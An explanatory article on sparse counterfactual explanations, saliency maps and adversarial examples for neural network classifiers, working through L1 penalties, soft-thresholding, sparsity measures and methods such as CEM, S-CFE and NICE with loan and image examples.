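# Sparse Counterfactual and Adversarial Explanations of Neural Network Decisions and Their Faithfulness

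## What do counterfactual, adversarial and gradient explanations show?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into good and bad risks or photographs into huskies and wolves. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn their sorting rule from labelled examples and store it as a long list of numbers called weights. In practice, there are too many weights for a person to work out a decision by reading them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) trains a small network to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student. Even that network has 941 weights, and networks for photographs can have millions.

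An alternative is to explain one decision at a time, in terms of the input. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different output from the model, shown to a person to explain the original output. A saliency map is a picture that scores each pixel by its influence on the output. Both depend on how the output changes with the input. Adversarial attacks, which are techniques for fooling networks, also depend on this and use nearly the same mathematics. Researchers often try to keep these explanations sparse, meaning that they involve few features, in the hope that people can then read them.

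A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one score per class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. The features of a loan application might be income and debt, while those of a colour photograph are three brightness values per pixel.

### One refused loan and one photograph

Wachter and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an applicant who earns £30,000 and fails to get a loan, but would have got it with £45,000. To see where such a figure could come from, imagine a bank with an unrealistically simple model. It uses income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and years at the current address:

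$$\text{score} = 0.2 \times \text{income} - 0.3 \times \text{debt} + 0.1 \times \text{years} - 6.5$$

With only two outcomes, a single score is enough, and the bank lends when it is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and five years at the same address scores −3. If the income were 45 and the rest stayed the same, the score would be exactly 0 and the bank would lend. This is one counterfactual explanation of the refusal. Paying off the whole debt would also bring the score to 0, as would another thirty years at the same address. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that alters the decision, but they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals because one might not help them. A counterfactual shows how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without revealing the model's internal logic, so the applicant never sees the formula.

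*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) retells the case of a classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow behind it. The network had learned to associate snow with wolves. Snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Now suppose the same network correctly labels a photograph of a wolf standing in snow as "wolf". A counterfactual explanation could be the same animal on grass, with the output "husky".

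An attack could also make the model output "husky" by changing every pixel too slightly for anyone to see. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed so that the model's output becomes wrong, usually by a change that people either miss or consider irrelevant. In the loan model, an applicant who overstates their years at one address by thirty gets the loan but is no more likely to repay it. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest change that alters a classification "a counterfactual by a different name", which is mathematically correct. They also point out that most attacks make small changes to many variables, whereas a readable explanation would change only a few.

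### The input gradient

The loan and the photograph also have an explanation that changes nothing. The input gradient is the vector of rates at which an output score changes as each input feature changes. For the score $f_c$ of class $c$ it is

$$\nabla_x f_c(x) = \left( \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_d} \right).$$

In the loan model the gradient is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1). Another £1,000 of income adds 0.2 to the score, another £1,000 of debt subtracts 0.3, and another year adds 0.1. Because the model is linear, the gradient is the same for every applicant, and dividing a shortfall in the score by the income entry gives the counterfactual. An applicant who is 3 short needs another £15,000 of income, since 3 / 0.2 = 15. The size of each entry depends on the units, though. If debt were measured in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, its entry would be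 −0.0003 and look negligible.

A neural network is not linear, so its gradient varies between inputs and describes the network's behaviour only near each one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) treated the network as approximately linear near one photograph and used the gradient there as if it were the weights of a linear model. They interpreted the gradient as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. To draw the saliency map, they took the absolute value of each entry and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The method takes little compute because it needs only one backward pass through the network. Because it uses absolute values, the map does not distinguish pixels that should be brighter from pixels that should be darker. For the wolf photograph, we would expect the map to show bright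 patches on the snow.

Gradients can mislead where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign $x$ no influence, although the output depends only on $x$.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. The score of feature $i$ is

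$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

The formula averages a feature's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is one half and $x$ changes by 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, the full rise of the function.

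The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline for the loan is an approved applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and five years at one address, whose score is 2.5. The refused applicant's score is 5.5 points lower. Integrated gradients assign −4 of that difference to income, −1.5 to debt and nothing to years, which are the same for both applicants. A different baseline would give a different split. The integral is harder to compute for a network, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line usually approximated it to within 5 percent.

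Two attribution methods can both satisfy the adding-up rule and still divide the credit differently. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of zero and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1, while a rival method from economics gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

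### Measuring size and sparsity

"Small change" is ambiguous until someone says how to measure it. Suppose a change to four features is $\delta = (3, 0, -4, 0)$. Four measures are in common use:

- L0 is the number of features changed, here 2.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, 3 + 4 = 7.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, 4.

The choice matters, as a comparison with a more even change makes plain.

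| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The first change is smaller by L0 and L1, while the second is smaller by L2 and L-infinity, even though it touches every feature. An attacker who wants to stay invisible will often use L-infinity, which measures only the largest change to any pixel and so allows small changes to all of them. Someone who wants a short explanation would ideally minimise L0, but this is hard, as *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) explains. L0 counts a tiny entry the same as a huge one, so its slope gives a search procedure no direction to follow, and only exhaustive search is sure to find the sparsest solution. L1 has a usable slope and tends to favour solutions with many zeros, which is why Wachter and colleagues based their search on it.

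Saliency maps need a different kind of measure. Doubling every score in a map doubles its L1 norm and leaves the picture as concentrated as before. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, ignores the overall scale. Take the absolute values $c$ of the $N$ entries and sort them from smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to largest, $c_{(N)}$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c \rVert_1} \cdot \frac{N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}.$$

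The index that Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, introduced compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \lVert c \rVert_1 / \lVert c \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}.$$

For both, a higher value means a sparser vector.

| Absolute values | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 4, 0) | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 1 |
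| (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The main difference is in the last two rows. Repeating a vector's entries leaves its Gini index unchanged but lowers its Hoyer index, which makes the Hoyer index awkward for comparing images of different sizes. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six requirements, including that repetition leave the measure unchanged. Only the Gini index met all six, and the Hoyer index failed only the one about repetition. The Gini index of a vector with $N$ entries, only one of them non-zero, is $1 - 1/N$. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives this value as 1.0, which is strictly true only in the limit of large $N$, but the difference is small for an image with hundreds of pixels.

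### Training a network to resist attacks

The explanations so far take the network as given. Its training can change them, and one kind of training matters especially here. Adversarial training is training on inputs perturbed to maximise the loss within a size limit, so that the network resists such perturbations. The loss $L$ is a number that is high when the network does badly on an example $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a minimum over a maximum:

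$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one example by changing each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum is over the weights $\theta$, so training aims for a network with low average loss even on attacked examples.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves every feature a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, according to the current input gradient. After each step, it moves any feature that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.

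This procedure could in principle miss much worse perturbations. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that attacks of the same type will not do much better.

Adversarial training can greatly increase a network's resistance to attack, but it can also substantially reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from 4.8 to 54.3 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9 to 80.5 percent.

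A network is robust if its output is hard to change with small perturbations. An adversarial explanation is the result of attacking a robust network, shown to a person to explain the network's decision. If invisible perturbations don't change the output, a successful attack may have to alter something a person can see.

### Valid, plausible, faithful, useful

People judge explanations by several criteria, and an explanation can meet some but not others. One criterion is validity, which means that the model gives the changed input the intended output. Running the model once on that input is enough to check this.

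A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input looks like real data of the target class. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would lower one student's grade, as predicted by their law-school network, to the average. The search reduced the student's earlier grade-point average from 3.1 to 3.0 and changed race from 0 to 0.3, although the data code race only as 0 for white or 1 for black. The counterfactual was valid because the network predicted the requested grade, but no such student can exist. More generally, Verma and colleagues explain that the smallest change that produces a different decision may result in an input far from anything in the training data, while a somewhat larger change keeps the input close to real cases.

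An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model itself computes or has learned. Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check, and each test defines it differently. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that validity does not guarantee faithfulness. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. The network gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7, but one was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and only the third looked much like a 7. The third method relied on an additional model that had learned what digits look like, so the realism of its result might come from that model and reveal little about the network being explained.

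A faithful explanation can also look absurd. A faithful map for the wolf photograph would highlight the snow. A map that outlined the animal would satisfy most viewers but mislead them about the network. Language researchers often use "plausibility" to mean this power to convince people rather than resemblance to real data. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses the word this way, and warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario", because people may act on it and it can have legal consequences.

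Explanations can also be judged by their usefulness to a person, who may want to contest a decision, get a better one next time, or catch an error by the model. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" can be valid, realistic and faithful, but the applicant can't become younger, though the explanation might help them contest the decision. Usefulness depends on the task, and people's approval of an explanation is weak evidence of it. In a study with 65 participants, Bhusal and colleagues found that people rated the saliency maps from one form of training as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings measure people's impressions of the maps and don't show whether anyone could use them to notice a mistake.

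### Why people want short explanations

Sparse explanations are preferred partly because a change to one or two variables is easier to communicate and understand than a change to forty. Chalasani and colleagues note that customers, data scientists and regulators would all like a simple explanation of a loan decision. People also tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes. In an experiment described in Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), participants read about several events and preferred an explanation that attributed them all to a single cause, pregnancy, over one that gave three separate causes.

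The preference for simple explanations has limits. *Explainable agency* (2024) reviews research in which people gave higher quality ratings to explanations with more causal mechanisms and to longer explanations. It also cites a hypothesis that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In one study it covers, participants favoured simplicity more for physical systems than for social ones. A loan decision has something of both, so an applicant might not choose the shortest explanation.

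According to *Explainable AI* (2017), experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo showed that people disproportionately prefer simpler explanations over more likely ones. People may therefore believe a short explanation more than they should.

Shortness alone does not make an explanation valid or useful, as the loan model shows. Raising the refused applicant's income by £12,000 and lowering their debt by £2,000 would bring their score to exactly 0. Without the debt change, the explanation is shorter but no longer valid, because the score is −0.6 and the applicant is still refused. Adding thirty years at the same address changes only one feature and is valid, but it is useless as advice to a 25-year-old, who has not been alive that long.

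The loss of faithfulness is harder to see. An applicant who reads only that £15,000 more income would have been enough may conclude that debt played no part, although in this model £1,000 of debt counts 1.5 times as much as £1,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues warn against the same inference in a higher-stakes example involving race. Once they restricted race to its two valid values, the counterfactuals for black students always changed race, and those for white students never did. A white student's explanation would therefore have left out race, and a reader who concluded that the network ignored race would have been wrong.

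## How does an L1 penalty limit a change to a few features?

Wachter and colleagues write the search for a counterfactual as a single optimisation problem. With $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the changed one and $y'$ for the wanted output, it is

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term is a prediction loss, which is zero when the model returns exactly the wanted output $y'$. The distance $d$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to that distance. The program searches for the best $x'$ at a fixed $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The optimisers that train neural networks can also run this search, but they change the input and hold the weights fixed. Because the search can stop at a local minimum, Wachter and colleagues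 start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

For the distance, they propose the L1 norm with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k = \operatorname{median}_j \big| X_{j,k} - \operatorname{median}_l X_{l,k} \big|.$$

Here $X_{j,k}$ is the value of feature $k$ for person $j$ in the data. The deviation for income is the median distance between people's incomes and the median income. If that is £8,000, then an £8,000 change in income adds 1 to the penalty. The same size of change therefore adds less to the penalty for a feature that varies a lot between people. A few very rich applicants would inflate a standard deviation but hardly affect this measure. The formula fails for yes-or-no features, because more than half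 of the people normally share the more common value, which makes the deviation zero and means dividing by zero. Such features need some other scale.

### The shape of the L1 ball

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of three features, A, B and C, with weights 2, 1 and 0.5, and must rise by 1 to change the decision. For now, let each feature's deviation be 1. Raising A by half a unit would be enough, as would raising B by one unit or C by two.

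Under L1, a unit of change adds the same penalty in every feature, so the penalty is smallest when the whole change goes into A, which has the largest weight. Reducing the change in A by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2, and B must change by 0.2 to make that up, so the total change grows from 0.5 to 0.6. L2 squares each change, so the first small change to a feature adds almost nothing to the penalty and further changes add more and more. The penalty is therefore smallest when the change is spread across the features in proportion to their weights. Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so once A has moved by some amount, B and C can move just as far without increasing the penalty.

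| Smallest change by | Change to (A, B, C) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L2 | (0.38, 0.19, 0.10) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| L-infinity | (0.29, 0.29, 0.29) | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The same result has a geometric explanation. Mathematicians call the set of all changes up to a certain size a ball, even when it isn't round. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) contrasts the L2 ball, which is round and favours no direction, with the L1 ball, which is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. The corners of the L1 ball lie on the axes, where only one feature changes. If the L1 ball grows until it touches the plane of all changes that raise the score by exactly 1, it touches at the corner (0.5, 0, 0). The L2 ball touches the plane at a point where every feature changes. The L-infinity ball is a cube and also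 touches at a corner, but at a cube's corners all features change equally.

The statistician Robert Tibshirani drew this picture in 1996 for regression with an L1 penalty. According to *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025), it is why people call the L1 norm "sparsity-inducing". The argument would fail if A and B had equal weights, because a whole edge of the L1 ball would touch the plane and any split of the change between A and B would be equally small.

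### Soft-thresholding, line by line

A network's score is not linear, so a program has to approach the minimum in steps. Ordinary gradient descent has trouble with L1 because the slope of $|\delta|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. With a fixed step size, a feature's change that should stay at zero tends to alternate between positive and negative values.

Proximal gradient descent avoids this by handling the penalty separately. Write the objective as $g(\delta) + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1$, where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $g$ contains everything smooth, including the prediction loss. Each round has two steps:

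1. Take an ordinary gradient step that ignores the penalty: $z = \delta - \alpha \nabla g(\delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
2. For each feature $i$, replace $z_i$ with the number $u$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(u - z_i)^2 + t|u|$, where $t = \alpha\beta$.

Step 2 has an exact solution. If $u$ is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives $u - z_i + t = 0$, so $u = z_i - t$. This is positive only if $z_i > t$. If $u$ is negative, the same calculation gives $u = z_i + t$, which is negative only if $z_i < -t$. When $z_i$ lies between $-t$ and $t$, neither solution exists and the minimum is at the kink, $u = 0$. Together:

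$$S_t(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i - t & \text{if } z_i > t \\ 0 & \text{if } |z_i| \le t \\ z_i + t & \text{if } z_i < -t \end{cases}$$

This is the soft-thresholding rule, which *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) credits to Donoho and Johnstone. It moves every entry towards zero by $t$ without crossing zero, so entries with magnitude $t$ or less become exactly zero. A squared L2 penalty in step 2 would instead give $u = z_i / (1 + 2t)$, which shrinks every entry by the same proportion and never makes a non-zero entry zero.

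The three-feature example uses $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, so $t = 0.1$, and starts from no change.

| Round | After the gradient step | After soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.30, 0.10, 0) |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.16, 0.03) | (0.32, 0.06, 0) |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.12, 0.03) | (0.34, 0.02, 0) |
| 4 | (0.46, 0.08, 0.03) | (0.36, 0, 0) |

The change to C stays at zero, and the change to B returns to zero in round 4. The change to A levels off at 0.375, which raises the score by only 0.75. The penalty has selected the right feature, but it has also shrunk the change too much to alter the decision, so the search has to raise $\lambda$. In this example the shortfall in the score is $1/(4\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 10$ reduces it from 0.25 to 0.025.

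Wachter and colleagues accept a small miss of this kind. They trained a network to predict diabetes risk from eight facts about women of Pima heritage, and asked what would have to differ for the risk score to be 0.5. The changes in the three explanations they print all give a score of 0.51. Two explanations change only the insulin level, and the third changes insulin and glucose.

### The scale decides which feature changes

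So far every deviation has been 1. Suppose instead that people in the data differ little in A, and the deviations for A, B and C are 0.2, 1 and 1. Changing A by one unit now adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the penalty. Raising the score by 1 through A therefore adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, compared with 1 through B and 2 through C. The change with the smallest penalty is now (0, 1, 0).

Only the thresholds in the algorithm change. *Conditional Gradient Algorithms for Rank-One Matrix Approximations with a Sparsity Constraint* (2011) gives the version of soft-thresholding with a separate penalty weight for each feature. A's threshold is now 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the first round turns (0.40, 0.20, 0.10) into (0, 0.10, 0), which eliminates A. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the explanation has switched from A to B because of how much other people vary in these features. For a linear score, the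 method always selects the feature with the largest product of weight and deviation, so a reader can't conclude that the selected feature has the largest weight.

Wachter and colleagues found the same dependence in their law-school example, where they tried three distances. These are the results for the student whose predicted grade was to fall to the average, now with race restricted to its two valid values:

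| Distance | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| Squared L2, no scaling | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Squared L2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| L1, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.1 | 34.0 |

Without scaling, the search mostly changed the grade average, because grades span a much smaller range than exam scores. For another student, it raised the grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Scaling moved nearly all of the change to the exam score. L1 then removed the remaining change of 0.1 in the grade average, so only the exam score changed. Most of the difference between the explanations therefore comes from scaling rather than L1.

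Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice that people should adapt to the subject and the task. They also defend it for people checking their own records for mistakes. If errors in a record are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which allows for occasional large errors, L1 is the natural measure of how unlikely a set of errors is.

### Explaining by what is absent

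*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses an L1 penalty to find features whose absence matters. Its Contrastive Explanations Method borrows the idea of a "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills, the pertinent negatives, points to flu. For a handwritten digit, a pertinent negative is missing ink. In one example, the network labels an image as 3 partly because it lacks a short horizontal line at the top, which would change the label to 5.

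The method finds the line by solving

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\, \ell(x, \delta) + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x + \delta) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\delta$ may add ink but not remove it. The loss $\ell$ is the score of the original class minus the best score of any other class, and it stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds realistic digits well and strange ones badly, so its error serves as a penalty for implausible images. A companion search finds pertinent positives, a small part of the existing ink that is enough by itself to get the same label.

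The two middle terms form the elastic-net penalty, a mixture of L1 and squared L2. Take the three-feature example again, with all deviations set back to 1, and suppose the score must rise by exactly 1. When $\beta$ is 1 or more, only A changes, and the best change is (0.5, 0, 0). At $\beta = 0.5$ the best change is (0.45, 0.10, 0). Below about 0.29, C changes too, and at $\beta = 0$ the best change is the L2 solution from the table above. The number of features in the explanation therefore depends on the choice of $\beta$.

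The autoencoder counteracts the L1 penalty. When Dhurandhar and colleagues added it in their digit experiments, the highlighted strokes became thicker, using more pixels at the same level of classifier confidence. They found these images easier to interpret, so for images, at least, the explanation with the fewest pixels may not be the most readable.

They also applied the method to a company's invoices, which a network sorted into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but involved a risky type of goods. The pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties, and an expert agreed that a listing would have blocked the invoice. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted the pertinent negatives for 94.7 percent of them and the pertinent positives for 90.3 percent. They accepted the positives from two other methods for 88.2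 and 86.6 percent, a difference of only one or two invoices. The test measured whether experts found the reasons suitable, not whether the network used them.

### Deleting part of a picture

L1 can also limit how much of an image an explanation covers. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal stops a network from recognising an object. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it, usually by blurring. If $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after deletion, the problem is

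$$\min_{m} \; \lambda \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big).$$

The L1 term here is the deleted area, with a half-blurred pixel counting as half a pixel. The other term is the score for the object's class, which the deletion should lower.

On its own, this formula gave some masks that lowered the score by exploiting quirks of the network. One mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp marks in the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. To make such fine patterns harder to form, Fong and Vedaldi learned the mask at a low resolution, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels during the search.

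The resulting masks could uncover a shortcut. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon more than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. Fong and Vedaldi examined some of the training images for that class and found that spoons seemed to be more common than jars. The method did badly on very small objects, which they attribute to the L1 and smoothness penalties.

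Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi criticised the use of a penalty at all in a 2019 follow-up, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. The class score, the area and the smoothness have no common unit, so different settings of $\lambda$ give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. They instead fixed the area in advance, for instance at 10 percent of the image, and looked for the region of that size that best preserved the score. To hold the area at its target, they sorted the mask's values and penalised any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. Repeating this for several areas shows how much of the image the network needs. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15 percent of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

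### Where L1 departs from a count

In the three-feature example, the smallest L1 change and the change to the fewest features both alter just one feature. The two can differ when features have limits. Suppose A can rise by at most 0.3. The smallest L1 change is then (0.3, 0.4, 0), with a total of 0.7. Changing B alone by 1 would also work and would alter only one feature, but its L1 size is 1. Limits like this are common, since a pixel cannot be brighter than white and a loan applicant can raise their income only so far.

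An L1 penalty is also hard to apply to categorical features, because a change from one occupation to another has no natural size. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) uses L1 for numerical features and a count of changes for categorical ones. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) defines the best counterfactual using a distance and a separate penalty on the number of changed features.

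A count also has a simple proximal step called hard-thresholding, as *Nonsmoothness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains. It leaves $z_i$ unchanged when $|z_i|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2t}$ and otherwise sets it to zero. But the problem is no longer convex, so the search can end in different places depending on where it starts.

### S-CFE: a limit on the count, plus plausibility

Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *S-CFE*, build on this idea. Their objective adds up the squared L2 distance, a loss for missing the target class, a sparsity term and a term that rewards inputs in regions where the target class is common. They estimate how common inputs are in three ways. One places a small bump of density on every training example, another fits a mixture of bell curves, and the third measures the distance to a weighted average of nearby examples from the target class. Each round of the algorithm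 goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of all the smooth terms and take a step against it.
2. Apply the proximal step for the sparsity term and for the allowed range of each feature.
3. Move a little further in the direction of the latest change, which speeds up the search.

In the strictest version, the user sets a maximum number of features, $m$. Step 2 then allows changes only to the $m$ features that matter most to the step, and resets the others.

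One example of the method turns an image of a 9 into a 4. With the sparsity term alone, the search changes a few pixels and the result resembles an adversarial example. With the plausibility term alone, it changes many pixels and the result looks unrealistic. With both terms, it changes a few pixels and the result looks like a 4.

Sadiku and colleagues also compared three sparsity terms on neural networks: a limit on the number of features changed, an L1 penalty, and an intermediate penalty based on the square roots of the changes. The table gives the average number of features changed with each term.

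| Data | Limit on the count | Square-root penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 12 features | 2 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Wine, 13 features | 2 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Handwritten digits, 784 pixels | 25 | 77 | 115 |

The figures for the count limit are settings that the experimenters chose, not results. With the limit at 25 pixels, 99.1 percent of the changed digits still got the intended label, compared with 99.3 percent for L1. It is more surprising that L1 changed about half of the features on both small datasets, probably because the squared distance and the plausibility term both favour small changes to many features. A larger L1 weight would have left fewer features changed, so the figures depend on how the experimenters tuned each method.

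The local outlier factor measures plausibility by comparing how crowded the data are around an input with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Values near 1 are normal, and values above 1.5 suggest an outlier. For the digits, when the method used the mixture of bell curves, the count limit scored 1.21 and L1 scored 1.47. With the nearest-example version, the count limit scored 1.30 and L1 scored 1.32, while the square-root penalty did better, at 1.20. Changing fewer features therefore doesn't reliably make the result more or less plausible, but it can require larger changes. On the wine data, the average L2 distance was 3.31 with the count limit and 2.83 with L1.

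The test on linear classifiers is harder to interpret. S-CFE changed exactly one feature per explanation, but principal component analysis had already replaced the original measurements with eight weighted mixtures of them. Changing one mixture generally changes many of the original measurements, so a one-feature explanation could be long when translated back into those measurements.

### Shortening a finished counterfactual

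Another approach is to take a counterfactual from any method and undo the changes it doesn't need. In the three-feature example, a search might return (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), which raises the score by 1.35. Resetting B and C leaves a rise of exactly 1, which is still enough to change the decision. This works only when the counterfactual raises the score more than necessary. The smallest L2 change, (0.38, 0.19, 0.10), raises it by only the required amount, so resetting any feature would restore the original decision.

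Sharma, Henderson and colleagues (2022) handle such cases in *FASTER-CE* by resetting every feature except one and checking the decision. If the decision has reverted, they move the remaining feature further until the decision changes again or the attempt fails. They warn that this takes time and may make the counterfactual less realistic.

*xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) presents a software library that reduces the number of changed features in counterfactuals from any generator. The library pairs each original input with a counterfactual and estimates how much each changed feature contributed to the new output. It then builds a version with a limited number of changes that is meant to keep the new decision. Zhu and You report up to 50 percent fewer modified features, although the largest reduction they print is 45.3 percent. They tested four generators on data about credit and criminal reoffending,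 and nine of the twelve reductions were below 15 percent. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, the library removed 10.4 percent of the changes on one dataset and 13.8 percent on the other, so that method had left some unnecessary changes.

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) builds an explanation by adding changes rather than removing them. It finds the most similar training example that the model correctly assigns to the other class. It then copies that example's values into the original input one feature at a time, always choosing the feature that moves the score most, until the decision changes. In the worst case it copies every value and ends with the training example itself, so it always finds a counterfactual. It needs no gradients, so it also works for models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

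Brughmans and colleagues tested four versions of NICE and six rival methods on 40 datasets. For neural networks, the version that aims for sparsity had an average sparsity rank of 1.42 among the ten methods, and the best rival had 3.16. Part of this lead comes from the scoring. A method got the worst rank whenever it found no counterfactual, and five of the six rivals found none for at least a fifth of the inputs.

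The sparse counterfactuals also worked less often on a different model. Among counterfactuals made for the neural network, 94.3 percent of those that used a whole training example also changed the decision of a random forest trained on the same data, compared with 68.3 percent of the sparse versions. An applicant who follows advice to change fewer features is therefore more likely to be refused again if the bank has replaced its model in the meantime.

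Copying the most influential feature first minimizes the number of features copied when the score is linear. When features interact, later choices can make an earlier one unnecessary, and the algorithm doesn't check for a shorter list.

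## Can a change be proved to be the smallest possible?

A counterfactual that works shows only that the smallest change is no larger than this one. To prove that it is the smallest, someone has to rule out every smaller change. A gradient search cannot do this, because it examines only the inputs along its own path. Imagine a small network with one feature, $x$, that approves an input when this score is zero or more:

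$$s(x) = 0.2x - 1 + 1.4 \max(0, -x - 1)$$

At $x = 0$ the score is −1. It rises slowly to the right, so a gradient search moves right and stops near $x = 5$. To the left, the score falls until $x = -1$, then climbs steeply and reaches zero at $x = -2$, so the smallest change is 2, not 5. Wachter and colleagues restart their search from random points. A restart at −3 would find the better answer, but no number of restarts would prove that nothing closer exists. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that most existing methods likewise return a counterfactual that works but can't guarantee that it is the best one.

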